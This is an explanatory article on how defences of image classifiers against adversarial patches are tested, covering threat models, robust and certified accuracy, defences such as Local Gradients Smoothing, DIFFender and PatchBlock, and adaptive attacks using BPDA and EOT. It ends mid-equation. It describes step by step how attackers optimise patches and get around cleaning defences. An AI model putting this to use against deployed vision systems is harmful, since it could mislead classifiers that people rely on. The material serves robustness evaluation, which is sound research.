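# How defences of image classifiers against adversarial patches and other local distortions are tested

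## What local distortions are and how a defence is scored

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list. A local distortion is a change to part of the image, such as a printed patch, a few altered pixels, or noise or blur in small squares. The best-studied kind is the adversarial patch, a connected region whose pixels an attacker may set to any value to cause a wrong label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard network labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

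A defence is an addition or change to the classifier meant to keep the label correct when someone has tampered with part of the image. To show that one of the many proposed defences works, researchers have to state what the attacker may do and then count the images the classifier still labels correctly. Both steps vary a good deal across published results.

### Scores, losses and gradients

Each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The network $f$ turns this list into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

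$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The 97% for the banana is a number of this kind.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on an image $x$ with true label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log \pi_y(x)$, which is about 0.03 when the network gives the true class a probability of 97% and about 4.6 when it gives 1%. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, and an attacker changes the image to raise it while the weights stay fixed.

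The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, shows how to change the image to raise the loss. For each of the image's 150,528 numbers, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these rates in one backward pass. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every number whose gradient is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every number whose gradient is negative.

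One step of this sort is crude, because the gradient changes as the image does. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), described the stronger version, which takes many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

$S$ is the set of images the attacker may produce, and $\Pi_S$ moves the image back into that set after each step. In an attack on the whole image, $S$ contains the images that differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value. In a patch attack, $S$ contains the images that match the original everywhere outside the patch, so $\Pi_S$ restores the pixels outside the patch and clips those inside it to the range from 0 to 1. Most white-box attacks in this field are versions of this loop.

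*Adversarial Patch Attacks*, an example from SecML-Torch, a software library for such tests, takes a photograph of a sports car and lets the attack change only a rectangle of 20 by 120 pixels around the number plate. Ten steps of size 0.01 are enough to make a vision transformer mislabel the car. The example demonstrates the method on one image and is not a measurement.

### How an attacker makes a patch

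The simpler case is a patch for one image. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere. With $\delta$ for the content of the patch and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

so the patch replaces what was there and does not mix with it. Their procedure runs as follows.

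1. Pick a target label and a square near a corner of the image, where it is unlikely to cover the main object.
2. Paste the current patch into the image and compute the class scores.
3. Take a gradient step on $\delta$ that raises the score of the target label and lowers the score of the label that the network currently prefers.
4. If the result has to be a displayable image, clip $\delta$ to the range from 0 to 1.
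5. Stop when the target label reaches 90% confidence, or after 10,000 rounds.

The square covered 42 by 42 pixels of a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area. The network was Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier of the time. Karmon and colleagues tried 100 or 110 combinations of image, target and position (the paper gives both numbers). The target label reached 90% confidence in 79% of them and was the top prediction in 91%, and in 98% the network no longer predicted the original label. For these runs they skipped the clipping step, so the patches contain values that no screen or printer can produce. Shifting a patch by a single pixel brought the original label back.

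Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that works on any scene. They defined an operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ that rotates and scales the patch $p$ by a transformation $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$. They then looked for the patch that does best on average:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \pi_{\hat y}\big(A(p,x,l,t)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat y$ is the target label. In practice each round draws random images, places and transformations, pastes the patch in, and takes a gradient step on the patch. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from earlier work on printed objects. The averaging stops the patch from depending on one background or one exact position. Karmon and colleagues later used nearly the same procedure for a second set of patches, which they could move between images.

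A patch with this kind of robustness has to cover more of the image. Brown and colleagues trained patches on five ImageNet networks together, on a single network, and on four networks with a fifth held back for the test, and compared them with a plain picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted each patch at random places into 400 test images. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that a patch needed to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tests on networks it was trained on, and about 35% if it also had to pass as something harmless.

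The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. For 2,800 patched images, Karmon and colleagues computed the pixel changes that would undo the wrong label and found the 42 by 42 area where those changes were largest. That area overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in under 1% by most of their measures. Their patches were much smaller than Brown's, so each group may be right about its own patches. The disagreement matters in practice because some defences search for a patch by looking for large gradients.

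### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove the claim that the defence works. They also count a defence as broken only if the attack stays within its threat model. Fooling it with a larger patch than the threat model allows still provides useful information about the defence's limits.

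A local distortion is described first by its size, usually given as a share of the image's pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2.04% of a 224 by 224 image (1,024 of 50,176 pixels). It can look larger than that percentage suggests, because it spans a seventh of the image's width. On the 32 by 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2.4%.

The most common shape is a single square. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes one square with any content at any place, as does *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Allowing other shapes gives the attacker more options. Xiang and colleagues note that a rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image can have thousands of shapes, from a line one pixel thick to a 22 by 22 square. The number of patches also varies, and *Filtered-ViT* (2025) uses between one and four.

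Position matters because a small patch in a corner rarely hides the object. *Filtered-ViT* keeps its patches in the corners, as Karmon and colleagues did for single images. An attacker who can put a square of side $n$ anywhere in an image of side $m$ has $(m-n+1)^2$ possible positions, or 37,249 for the 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image.

Most threat models allow any pixel value between 0 and 1, the range that can be displayed. When Karmon and colleagues put their movable patches on 100 new images, patches with unrestricted values removed the original label every time, while patches limited to displayable values did so in 78.9% of cases. A threat model can also be stricter and require the patch to resemble a given picture, or allow only noise or blur.

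The attacker's knowledge is the detail that authors most often leave vague. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or has no access at all. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that a secret method is no protection. Authors use "white-box" both for knowledge of the classifier and for knowledge of the defence. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes a white-box attacker with full knowledge of the victim network and a patch trained beforehand. Papers should also state what the defender knows. *CertMask* (2025) assumes that the defender knows the size of the patch, whereas *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) does not.

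*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) sorts black-box attackers by what they get from the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on another network and never queries the target. Score-based attackers see the class scores, and decision-based attackers see only the final label. For score-based and decision-based attackers, the number of queries is part of the threat model. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) draw thin coloured rectangles on an image and keep those that lower the score of the original label. With about 2% of the area and 10,000 queries, they changed the label that the network ResNet-50 gave to 98.4% of images. Forcing one particular wrong label succeeded for 43.0% of images, or 27.2% with half the queries. Their area limit applies to the average over a batch of images, so the rectangles may cover more than 2% of a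 single image.

Two success rates rarely measure the same thing because so many settings can vary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) rules out directly comparing rates from different threat models.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it would still label correctly whatever the attacker did within the threat model. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, write it in essentially this form:

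$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\min_{p\in P,\; l\in \mathcal{L}} \mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,p,l)) = y\}\right]$$

Here $f(\cdot)$ is the predicted label, $P$ is the set of allowed patches and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of allowed locations. The bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum for an image is 1 only if the label is right for every allowed patch at every allowed location, so one successful patch makes it 0. The formula averages these minimums over images.

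Because of the order of its two operations, the formula lets the attacker choose a new patch for each image, while Brown and colleagues use one universal patch for all images. A universal patch can never reduce accuracy more than the best patch for each image, so accuracy measured with universal patches alone is at least as high as the robust accuracy and often higher.

Nobody can compute the minimum by trying every distortion. A 5 by 5 colour patch with 256 levels per number has about $10^{180}$ possible contents, and it fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 places. Random sampling can't replace an exhaustive search, because it is likely to miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have about one chance in a thousand of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker who searches for the fault deliberately may find it quickly.

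An attack settles the matter in one direction only. If it finds a patch that changes the label, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, a better patch may still exist, because the search may have started badly, stopped early or followed useless gradients. The share of images that survive, the empirical robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack, especially one built with knowledge of the defence, can only bring it down. Proofs err the other way. When a proof covers every patch in the threat model, the image is certainly robust, but when the proof fails, the image may be robust all the same, since the methods of proof rely on cautious estimates. The share of images with a proof is the certified accuracy, and so

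$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

Chiang and colleagues report both an upper and a lower bound on accuracy under attack for a defence of their own, tested on CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches. The defence classified 33.9% of clean images correctly and 29.1% under a gradient attack. For 24.9% of images, they proved that it would be correct whatever the patch. Its accuracy against the worst possible patches therefore lies between 24.9% and 29.1%, allowing for sampling error because the attack was run on only 400 images. The undefended networks classified 66.5% of images correctly when clean and 0.4% under attack.

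Accuracy under an attack can be a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. In the same experiments, a defence that deletes suspicious regions scored 45.3% on clean images and 59.3% under a standard attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so 59.3% cannot be the robust accuracy and the attack was too weak to measure it.

Many papers instead report the attack success rate, usually the share of correctly classified images on which the attack causes an error. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack causes errors on 200 of those. The success rate is 25% and the empirical robust accuracy is 60%. If a second classifier labels 500 of the same 1,000 images correctly and the attack causes errors on 50 of those, the success rate is only 10%, but the robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate can therefore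 make a defence that greatly lowers clean accuracy look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues add that some authors count an attack as successful whenever the label changes, even if the original label was wrong.

### Defences, datasets and architectures

Defences fall into four broad families.

- Some clean the image before classification. Naseer, Khan and Porikli's *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) damps areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and others, under the name of purification, restore the image, often with a generative model.
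- Some find the patch and mask it, as *Concept-Based Masking* does.
- Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set, which takes heavy computation and, according to *STRAP-ViT*, has to be repeated for each threat model.
- Certified defences such as PatchCleanser and CertMask come with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the label of certain images.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) finds that defences tend to work against particular types of attack and that none works against all of them.

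Four datasets recur in the tests. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly crop its images to 224 by 224 pixels. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

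Most target models are convolutional networks or vision transformers (ViTs). Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, VGG and Inception, slide small filters over the image and combine the results layer by layer, so a patch first affects the features near it. ViTs cut the image into square blocks, often 16 by 16 pixels, and exchange information between all the blocks from the first layer on. Papers on transformers often call these blocks "patches" too, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. A 224 by 224 image has 196 blocks of this size, and a 32 by 32 adversarial patch touches between four and nine of them, depending on how it lines up with the grid.

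## Tests with attacks that ignore the defence

The simplest test of a defence uses a fixed attack, which takes no account of the defence. The tester attacks the undefended network, saves the altered images, runs them through the defence and counts the correct labels. For a defence that cleans each image with a function $h$ before the network $f$ classifies it, the attacker searches for

$$x' = \arg\max_{z \in S} L(z, y)$$

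where $L$ is the loss of the bare network and $S$ is the set of allowed images. The tester then checks whether $f(h(x')) = y$. Since $h$ plays no part in the search, the result describes an attacker who has never heard of the defence, such as someone who prints a ready-made patch. Running clean images through the same set-up shows how much accuracy the defence costs and how long it takes. None of this shows how the defence would fare against someone who had studied it, so the score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

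### Masking the patch or dimming it

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) compares a patch to a watermark that the defender has to remove, and later papers call its defence Digital Watermarking. The defence assumes that the pixels that decide the label are scattered across a natural photograph, while a patch puts them in one dense cluster. It works in four steps.

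1. Classify the image and compute a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel supports the predicted label. Hayes used guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that passes on only positive signals.
2. Keep the pixels above a threshold and close small holes between them.
3. Drop any region whose area falls below a second threshold.
4. Black out the regions that remain and classify the image again.

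Hayes rebuilt the attacks of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues and ran them against the network VGG-19 on 400 random ImageNet images. He scored the defence only on images where the attack had succeeded. Karmon's patches were optimised until the network gave a chosen wrong label 90% confidence. Against them, the defence restored the right label in 98.0% of cases when the patch covered 2% of the image, 93.4% at 5%, 67.2% at 10% and 15.3% at 25%. Its success rate fell similarly against Brown's toaster patches, from 95.9% to 9.0%. Cleaning an image usually took between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

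A second version of the defence receives the position of the patch, which no real defender would know, and fills that area from the surrounding pixels. It still restored 68.5% of images when the patch covered a quarter of the picture, and it took about 30 milliseconds. Comparing the two versions suggests that finding a large patch is harder than repairing the damage.

Hayes also tried an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, without aiming for high confidence. When the attack covered 2% of the image, the defence undid only 63.0% of these attacks, because they leave a weaker trace in the saliency map that the defence uses to find them. An attack's strength against an undefended network therefore doesn't reliably predict its strength against a defence.

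The cost on clean images was considerable. The defence mislabelled 12% of them, which took VGG-19 from 74.2% accuracy to 65.4%.

Naseer, Khan and Porikli also expected a patch to stand out, but in the pixels themselves. *Local Gradients Smoothing* starts from the image gradient, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixel values differ. It is unrelated to the gradient of the loss, and computing it requires no network. With $a$ and $b$ for the horizontal and vertical directions, its size at each pixel is

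$$\|\nabla x\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

The defence rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 across the image, which gives a map $g(x)$, and then dims each pixel in proportion:

$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x))$$

The defence clips the product $\lambda\, g(x)$ to the range from 0 to 1. With the strongest setting, $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with $g = 0.1$ loses 23% of its brightness, and any pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. Dimming every edge would also damage the object, so the defence divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and acts only on blocks whose average exceeds 0.1.

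The three researchers tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3. They put Karmon's patches at random places near the border and allowed up to 1,000 optimisation steps per image. For comparison, they ran Digital Watermarking and several general-purpose filters, including a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

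| Defence | Clean | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 55.7 |
| Digital Watermarking | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Median filter | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 22.0 |

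At $\lambda = 2.3$, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points, and the patches then reduce accuracy almost no further. With weaker smoothing, clean accuracy is less than two points higher, but larger patches reduce accuracy far more.

In the table, Digital Watermarking does better on attacked images than on clean ones. On a clean photograph the most salient region is usually the object to be classified, so the defence blacks it out. A patch draws saliency away from the object, so the defence masks the patch instead, and the fixed attack in effect helps. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so here it is at most 52.8%, whatever the other columns show. The defence also loses 22.8 points of accuracy on clean images, much more than the 8.8 points in Hayes's own test. His 400 images are too few for a precise figure, but sampling error alone would not produce a gap that wide, so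 the different network or different thresholds probably contributed.

The researchers tested larger patches separately, because a square covering 10% of the image would often hide the object. They prepared 1,000 images that Inception v3 labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. *Local Gradients Smoothing* restored 90.5% of them, Digital Watermarking 80% and the median filter 49.1%. The researchers also tried one adaptive attack using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the cleaning step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. On 1,000 random images with 2% patches, the attack succeeded on 18%, compared with 88% with no defence.

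### Finding the patch and repainting what it covered

Blacking out a patch removes the attack, but the blacked-out area can itself make the network misclassify the image. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, measured this effect on road signs. ResNet-50 labelled 73.9% of attacked images correctly when their defence blacked out the regions it had found, and 92.9% when it repainted them.

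Their defence is a neural network with a shared first stage and three outputs. One output traces the outline of the patch, where the picture breaks off abruptly. Another marks its area, using the abnormally large values that a patch produces in the deeper layers of a network. The third repaints the marked area. It first gives the pixels $x_m$ of the slightly enlarged patch region the same average and spread as the ring of pixels $x_n$ around it:

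$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{x_m - \mu(x_m)}{\sigma(x_m)}\,\sigma(x_n) + \mu(x_n)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Later layers fill in the detail. The training loss penalises differences from the original picture, both in the pixels and in the internal features that VGG-19 computes from them.

Chen and Wei trained their defence on the 2,500 largest images in the GTSRB training set and tested it on 800 others. They attacked ResNet-50, Inception v3 and VGG-19 with Brown's patches, Karmon's patches and photographs of real stickers, each covering 5% of the image. They searched for the position where each sticker did most harm. Over the nine combinations of network and attack, their defence averaged 87.1% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for *Local Gradients Smoothing* and 46.5% for Digital Watermarking. Its accuracy was lowest against stickers, between 78.3% and 83.9%. On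 clean images, the defence lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points.

The comparison favours the new defence because Chen and Wei trained it on images from the same attacks they used in the test, but ran the other defences with the default settings from the papers that introduced them. They report that a version trained on Brown's patches also works against Karmon's, which have a similar shape, but protects much less against patches with a very different shape or softer edges. They don't give figures for how much less. The 87.1% may be far too high if an attacker who knows nothing of the defence happens to use a round sticker.

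Chen and Wei's experiments also show how much fixed attacks can vary in strength. A universal version of Brown's patch left the undefended ResNet-50 with 45.1% accuracy, and patches made for each image separately left it with 2.4%. With the defence, accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 92.9% and 91.3%. They then ran BPDA against the defended ResNet-50, and accuracy fell by three to five points, to 89.4% with Brown's patches and 88.0% with Karmon's.

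Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, used a diffusion model for both jobs. This is a network that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. An earlier method, DiffPure, purifies an image by adding noise to all of it and having a diffusion model remove the noise. This works against faint changes spread over the whole image. Kang and colleagues found no amount of noise that worked on patches, because the patch survived a little noise, and a lot of noise destroyed the structure of the rest of the picture.

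They noticed something useful at a noise level of about one half, though. The model restored the background well but handled the patch differently each time, so two restorations of the same image disagreed mainly inside the patch. DIFFender turns this into a detector. It adds noise, predicts the clean picture in a single step with the text prompt "adversarial" or a tuned equivalent, and does so again with an empty prompt. It averages the difference over three rounds:

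$$\hat M = \mathrm{Binarize}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\left(x_a^i - x_b^i\right)\right), \qquad m = 3$$

The defence smooths and widens $\hat M$ to mark the region to repaint, and the same diffusion model fills it in. Repainting is slow because it needs the full sequence of denoising steps, so the defence repaints only when the first stage has found a patch. Kang and colleagues tuned the two prompts on eight attacked images, all with patches of Brown's type.

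Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran their main test on 512 ImageNet images that the classifiers, Inception v3 and the vision transformer Swin-S, labelled correctly. The results cover four attacks. An extended version of their work, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, labels two of them, Brown's and Karmon's patches, as adaptive. The group optimised these patches through the defence with BPDA and related techniques. The other two attacks ignored the defence. GDPA chooses both the content and the position of a patch, and RHDE searches for the best place for a realistic sticker.

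Against the fixed attacks, DIFFender raised the accuracy of Inception v3 from 64.8% to 75.0% for GDPA and from 39.8% to 53.5% for the stickers. With Swin-S, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.4% for GDPA and from 51.6% to 70.3% for the stickers. On clean images, the defence lost 8.6% of the correct labels with Inception v3 and 6.2% with Swin-S. Several older defences lowered accuracy against the stickers. JPEG compression, for example, reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 13.3%, a third of its undefended accuracy.

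The adaptive attacks did less damage than the stickers. On Inception v3, DIFFender kept 88.3% accuracy against Brown's patches and 71.9% against Karmon's. Without the defence, Brown's patches do more damage than the stickers, leaving 0% accuracy compared with 39.8%. Wei and colleagues attribute the difficulty of defending against the stickers to their irregular shapes and natural look. An attacker who can set pixels freely could copy a sticker into the image. If the stickers stayed within the 5% of the image area that the paper allows for its patches, robust accuracy against such an attacker is therefore at most 53.5%, and the adaptive attacks missed many patches that work.

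Scores also depend on patch size. Wei and colleagues varied the area of Brown's patches from 0.5% to 15%, with the prompts tuned for 5% only. DIFFender scored 86.1% at the smallest size, 88.3% at 5%, and 56.6% at 15%. Jedi, an older defence that looks for regions of unusually high entropy, scored 56.4% against patches of 1% and 67.6% against patches of 5%. Both defences did better at 5% than against smaller patches because smaller patches are harder to find. True robustness can't improve as the patch grows, because an attacker allowed a large patch can choose to alter only a small part of that area.

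The group also tried the defence, without retuning it, on a face-recognition network, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 60.7% against stickers and from 56.3% to 81.1% against GDPA. In a test with printed stickers on real objects from ten categories, the defence raised accuracy in frontal views from 28.9% to 80.9%.

### Looking for statistical outliers

Diffusion models need too much computation for a small camera or a cheap on-board computer. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for such devices that runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the classifier.

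PatchBlock slides a window, 50 pixels wide in the recommended setting, across the image. For each position it computes the mutual information between the window and its neighbours, a measure of how much the pixel values in one reveal about the values in the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The sum is zero when the two are independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high values where a window overlapped a patch. They pick out such windows with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that keep splitting the data until each item stands alone. Unusual items end up alone after few splits. The original method splits at random, but PatchBlock saves time by choosing the splits that separate the data best. It then simplifies the suspicious windows with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of simple patterns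 in order of importance. The defence keeps only enough patterns to retain 85 to 90% of the information.

The tests used random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. On a laptop, the defence raised accuracy on images with Brown's patch from 3.0% to 68.7% for ResNet-50, from 0.5% to 62.1% for VGG-19 and from 0% to 77.9% for a vision transformer. With Karmon's patches, accuracy with the defence was between 63.9% and 73.1%. Cleaning one image took about 0.07 seconds on the laptop and 0.32 seconds on the smallest device, two to six times as long as classifying it.

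In the comparison with earlier defences, PatchBlock beats the runner-up, which comes from the same group, by 1.6 points, about what one would expect from sampling error with 1,000 images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute differences between devices to such sampling and estimate them at around one point. However, the vision transformer's score under Karmon's patches is 72.9% on one device and 83.2% on another, a gap too large for sampling to explain and possibly a misprint. The researchers also claim a minimal loss of clean accuracy, but their tables give clean accuracy only for the undefended networks. The loss is unlikely to be zero, because the published algorithm selects a fixed share of the windows in every image, whether or not it contains a patch.

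Nobody in the project tested the defence against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. In the January 2026 preprint, Chattopadhyay and colleagues described an attacker who knows the network's architecture and the "defense strategy", but in the published version they replaced "defense strategy" with "other details". They acknowledged in both versions that adaptive attackers may do better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past many existing defences for object detectors, so whether this defence would withstand them is an important open question.

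### How far the choice of attack decides the score

Finding a patch and then masking or repainting it is still a prevailing defence, according to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026). The paper notes that researchers had tested these defences only against patches, not against attacks that spread a pattern over a whole surface.

Even among patches, scores depend heavily on the test. *Local Gradients Smoothing* kept 70.9% accuracy in its first test with small patches, but scored 53.9% in the PatchBlock comparison, with ResNet-50 and Brown's patch. On road signs, Chen and Wei measured scores from 37.0%, with VGG-19 and stickers covering 5% of the image, to 90.4%, with ResNet-50 and Karmon's patches covering 2%.

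A new fixed attack can also overturn an old result. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, noted that many defences depend on a patch being conspicuous, and designed patches that are hard to see. Their method looks for a position where the network is sensitive and the human eye is not, such as a busy texture. It then alters the picture's own pixels while preserving their base colour, with a penalty for visible differences. The optimisation uses only the undefended network, so it does not adapt to any particular defence. Dutta and Zhang report that these patches nevertheless made several leading defences ineffective. A good score against Brown's and Karmon's patches may therefore show little more than an ability to detect bright, noisy squares. Ruling out every patch of a given size requires a proof of the kind PatchCleanser provides.

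Hayes tried to break his own defence. He found that simply optimising a patch through the defence fails, because the patch soon becomes dense enough to trigger the mask, and once it is blacked out the attacker has no gradient to follow. He therefore kept the number of altered pixels at 2% of the image but scattered them over a wider area, which breaks up the dense cluster that the defence searches for. The attacker did not know the defence's thresholds and had to estimate them by trial. The defence restored 91.2% of the labels when the pixels were spread over 5% of the image, 73.3% at 10%, 29.9% at 25%, and 4.6% when the attacker could place them anywhere.

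Hayes wrote that this "trivially" defeats the defence. A defender could object that pixels scattered over the whole picture are not a local distortion and so fall outside the threat model. Hayes answered that few real attackers would limit themselves to local distortions, because anyone who uploads a picture to an online classification service controls the entire file.

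## Tests with attacks built against the defence

Hayes found that once his defence had blacked out a patch, the attacker had no gradient left to follow. Anyone who builds an adaptive attack faces some version of this problem. If the defence cleans each image with a function $h$, the attacker searches for

$$x' = \arg\max_{z \in S} L(h(z), y)$$

This attack differs from a fixed attack only in having $h$ inside the loss, so the attacker now optimises the same quantity that the tester measures. The score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is tight only if the search works well. Some defences hinder the search even though the adversarial images still exist.

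### Gradient masking and its remedies

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(h(x), y) = J_h(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_z L(z,y)\big|_{z=h(x)}$$

where $J_h(x)$ lists how fast each pixel of the cleaned image changes with each pixel of the original. Suppose $h$ rounds pixel values to a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel then leaves the rounded value as it was, so the rates in $J_h$ are zero almost everywhere and the attacker's loop stands still, although a larger change might well alter the label. This is gradient masking: the defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images.

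Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three causes and a remedy for each.

Rounding, thresholds and similar steps have no useful gradient. The remedy is BPDA. A cleaning step is supposed to return nearly the same picture, so $h(x) \approx x$, and its derivative should be close to that of a function that does nothing. The attacker runs the real $h$ forwards and pretends on the way back that it was absent:

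$$\nabla_x L(h(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(z,y)\big|_{z=h(x)}$$

Because each step is slightly wrong, the attack usually needs more steps. Where $h$ changes the picture too much for this shortcut, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that resembles $h$. The forward pass must still use $h$ itself. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

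Random defences give a different gradient on every run. Here the remedy is EOT, this time averaged over the random runs $t$ of the defence instead of over positions and backgrounds:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, L(t(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x L(t(x),y) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(t_k(x),y)$$

The remaining cause of unusable gradients is depth. A defence that runs a network many times in a row multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can vanish or explode. If the defence $h$ maps every image onto some set of natural-looking images, the attacker can search within that set by writing $x = r(z)$, with $r$ chosen so that $h(r(z)) = r(z)$. The defence leaves these images unchanged, so the attacker no longer has to differentiate through it.

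Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences trained the network on attacked images. The attacks made faint changes to every pixel, as in most early work on the subject.

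The same paper lists symptoms of masking that a tester can look for:

- An attack with a single large step does better than one with many small steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger distortion does not bring more success.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images.

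DIFFender's scores against Brown's patches, which were slightly higher at 5% of the image than at 0.5%, show the fourth symptom.

### Two cleaning defences retested

Chiang and colleagues applied this reasoning to *Local Gradients Smoothing* and Digital Watermarking. They kept the original networks, Inception v3 and VGG-19, and allowed patches only in the corners of ImageNet images, as in the earlier tests. They first ran an iterated fast gradient sign attack that did not account for the defence, and got scores close to the published ones. Then they built the defence into the attack. The table shows the percentage of images still labelled correctly.

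| Defence | Attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | ignores the defence | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | includes the defence | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the defence | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital Watermarking | includes the defence | 13 | 8 | 5 |

*Local Gradients Smoothing* needed no approximation. Its division into blocks and its threshold have no gradient, but the dimming itself does. With $T(x) = x\odot(1-\lambda g(x))$, the product rule gives, for output pixel $i$ and input pixel $j$,

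$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial x_j} = (1-\lambda g_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{i=j\} \;-\; \lambda\, x_i\, \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j}$$

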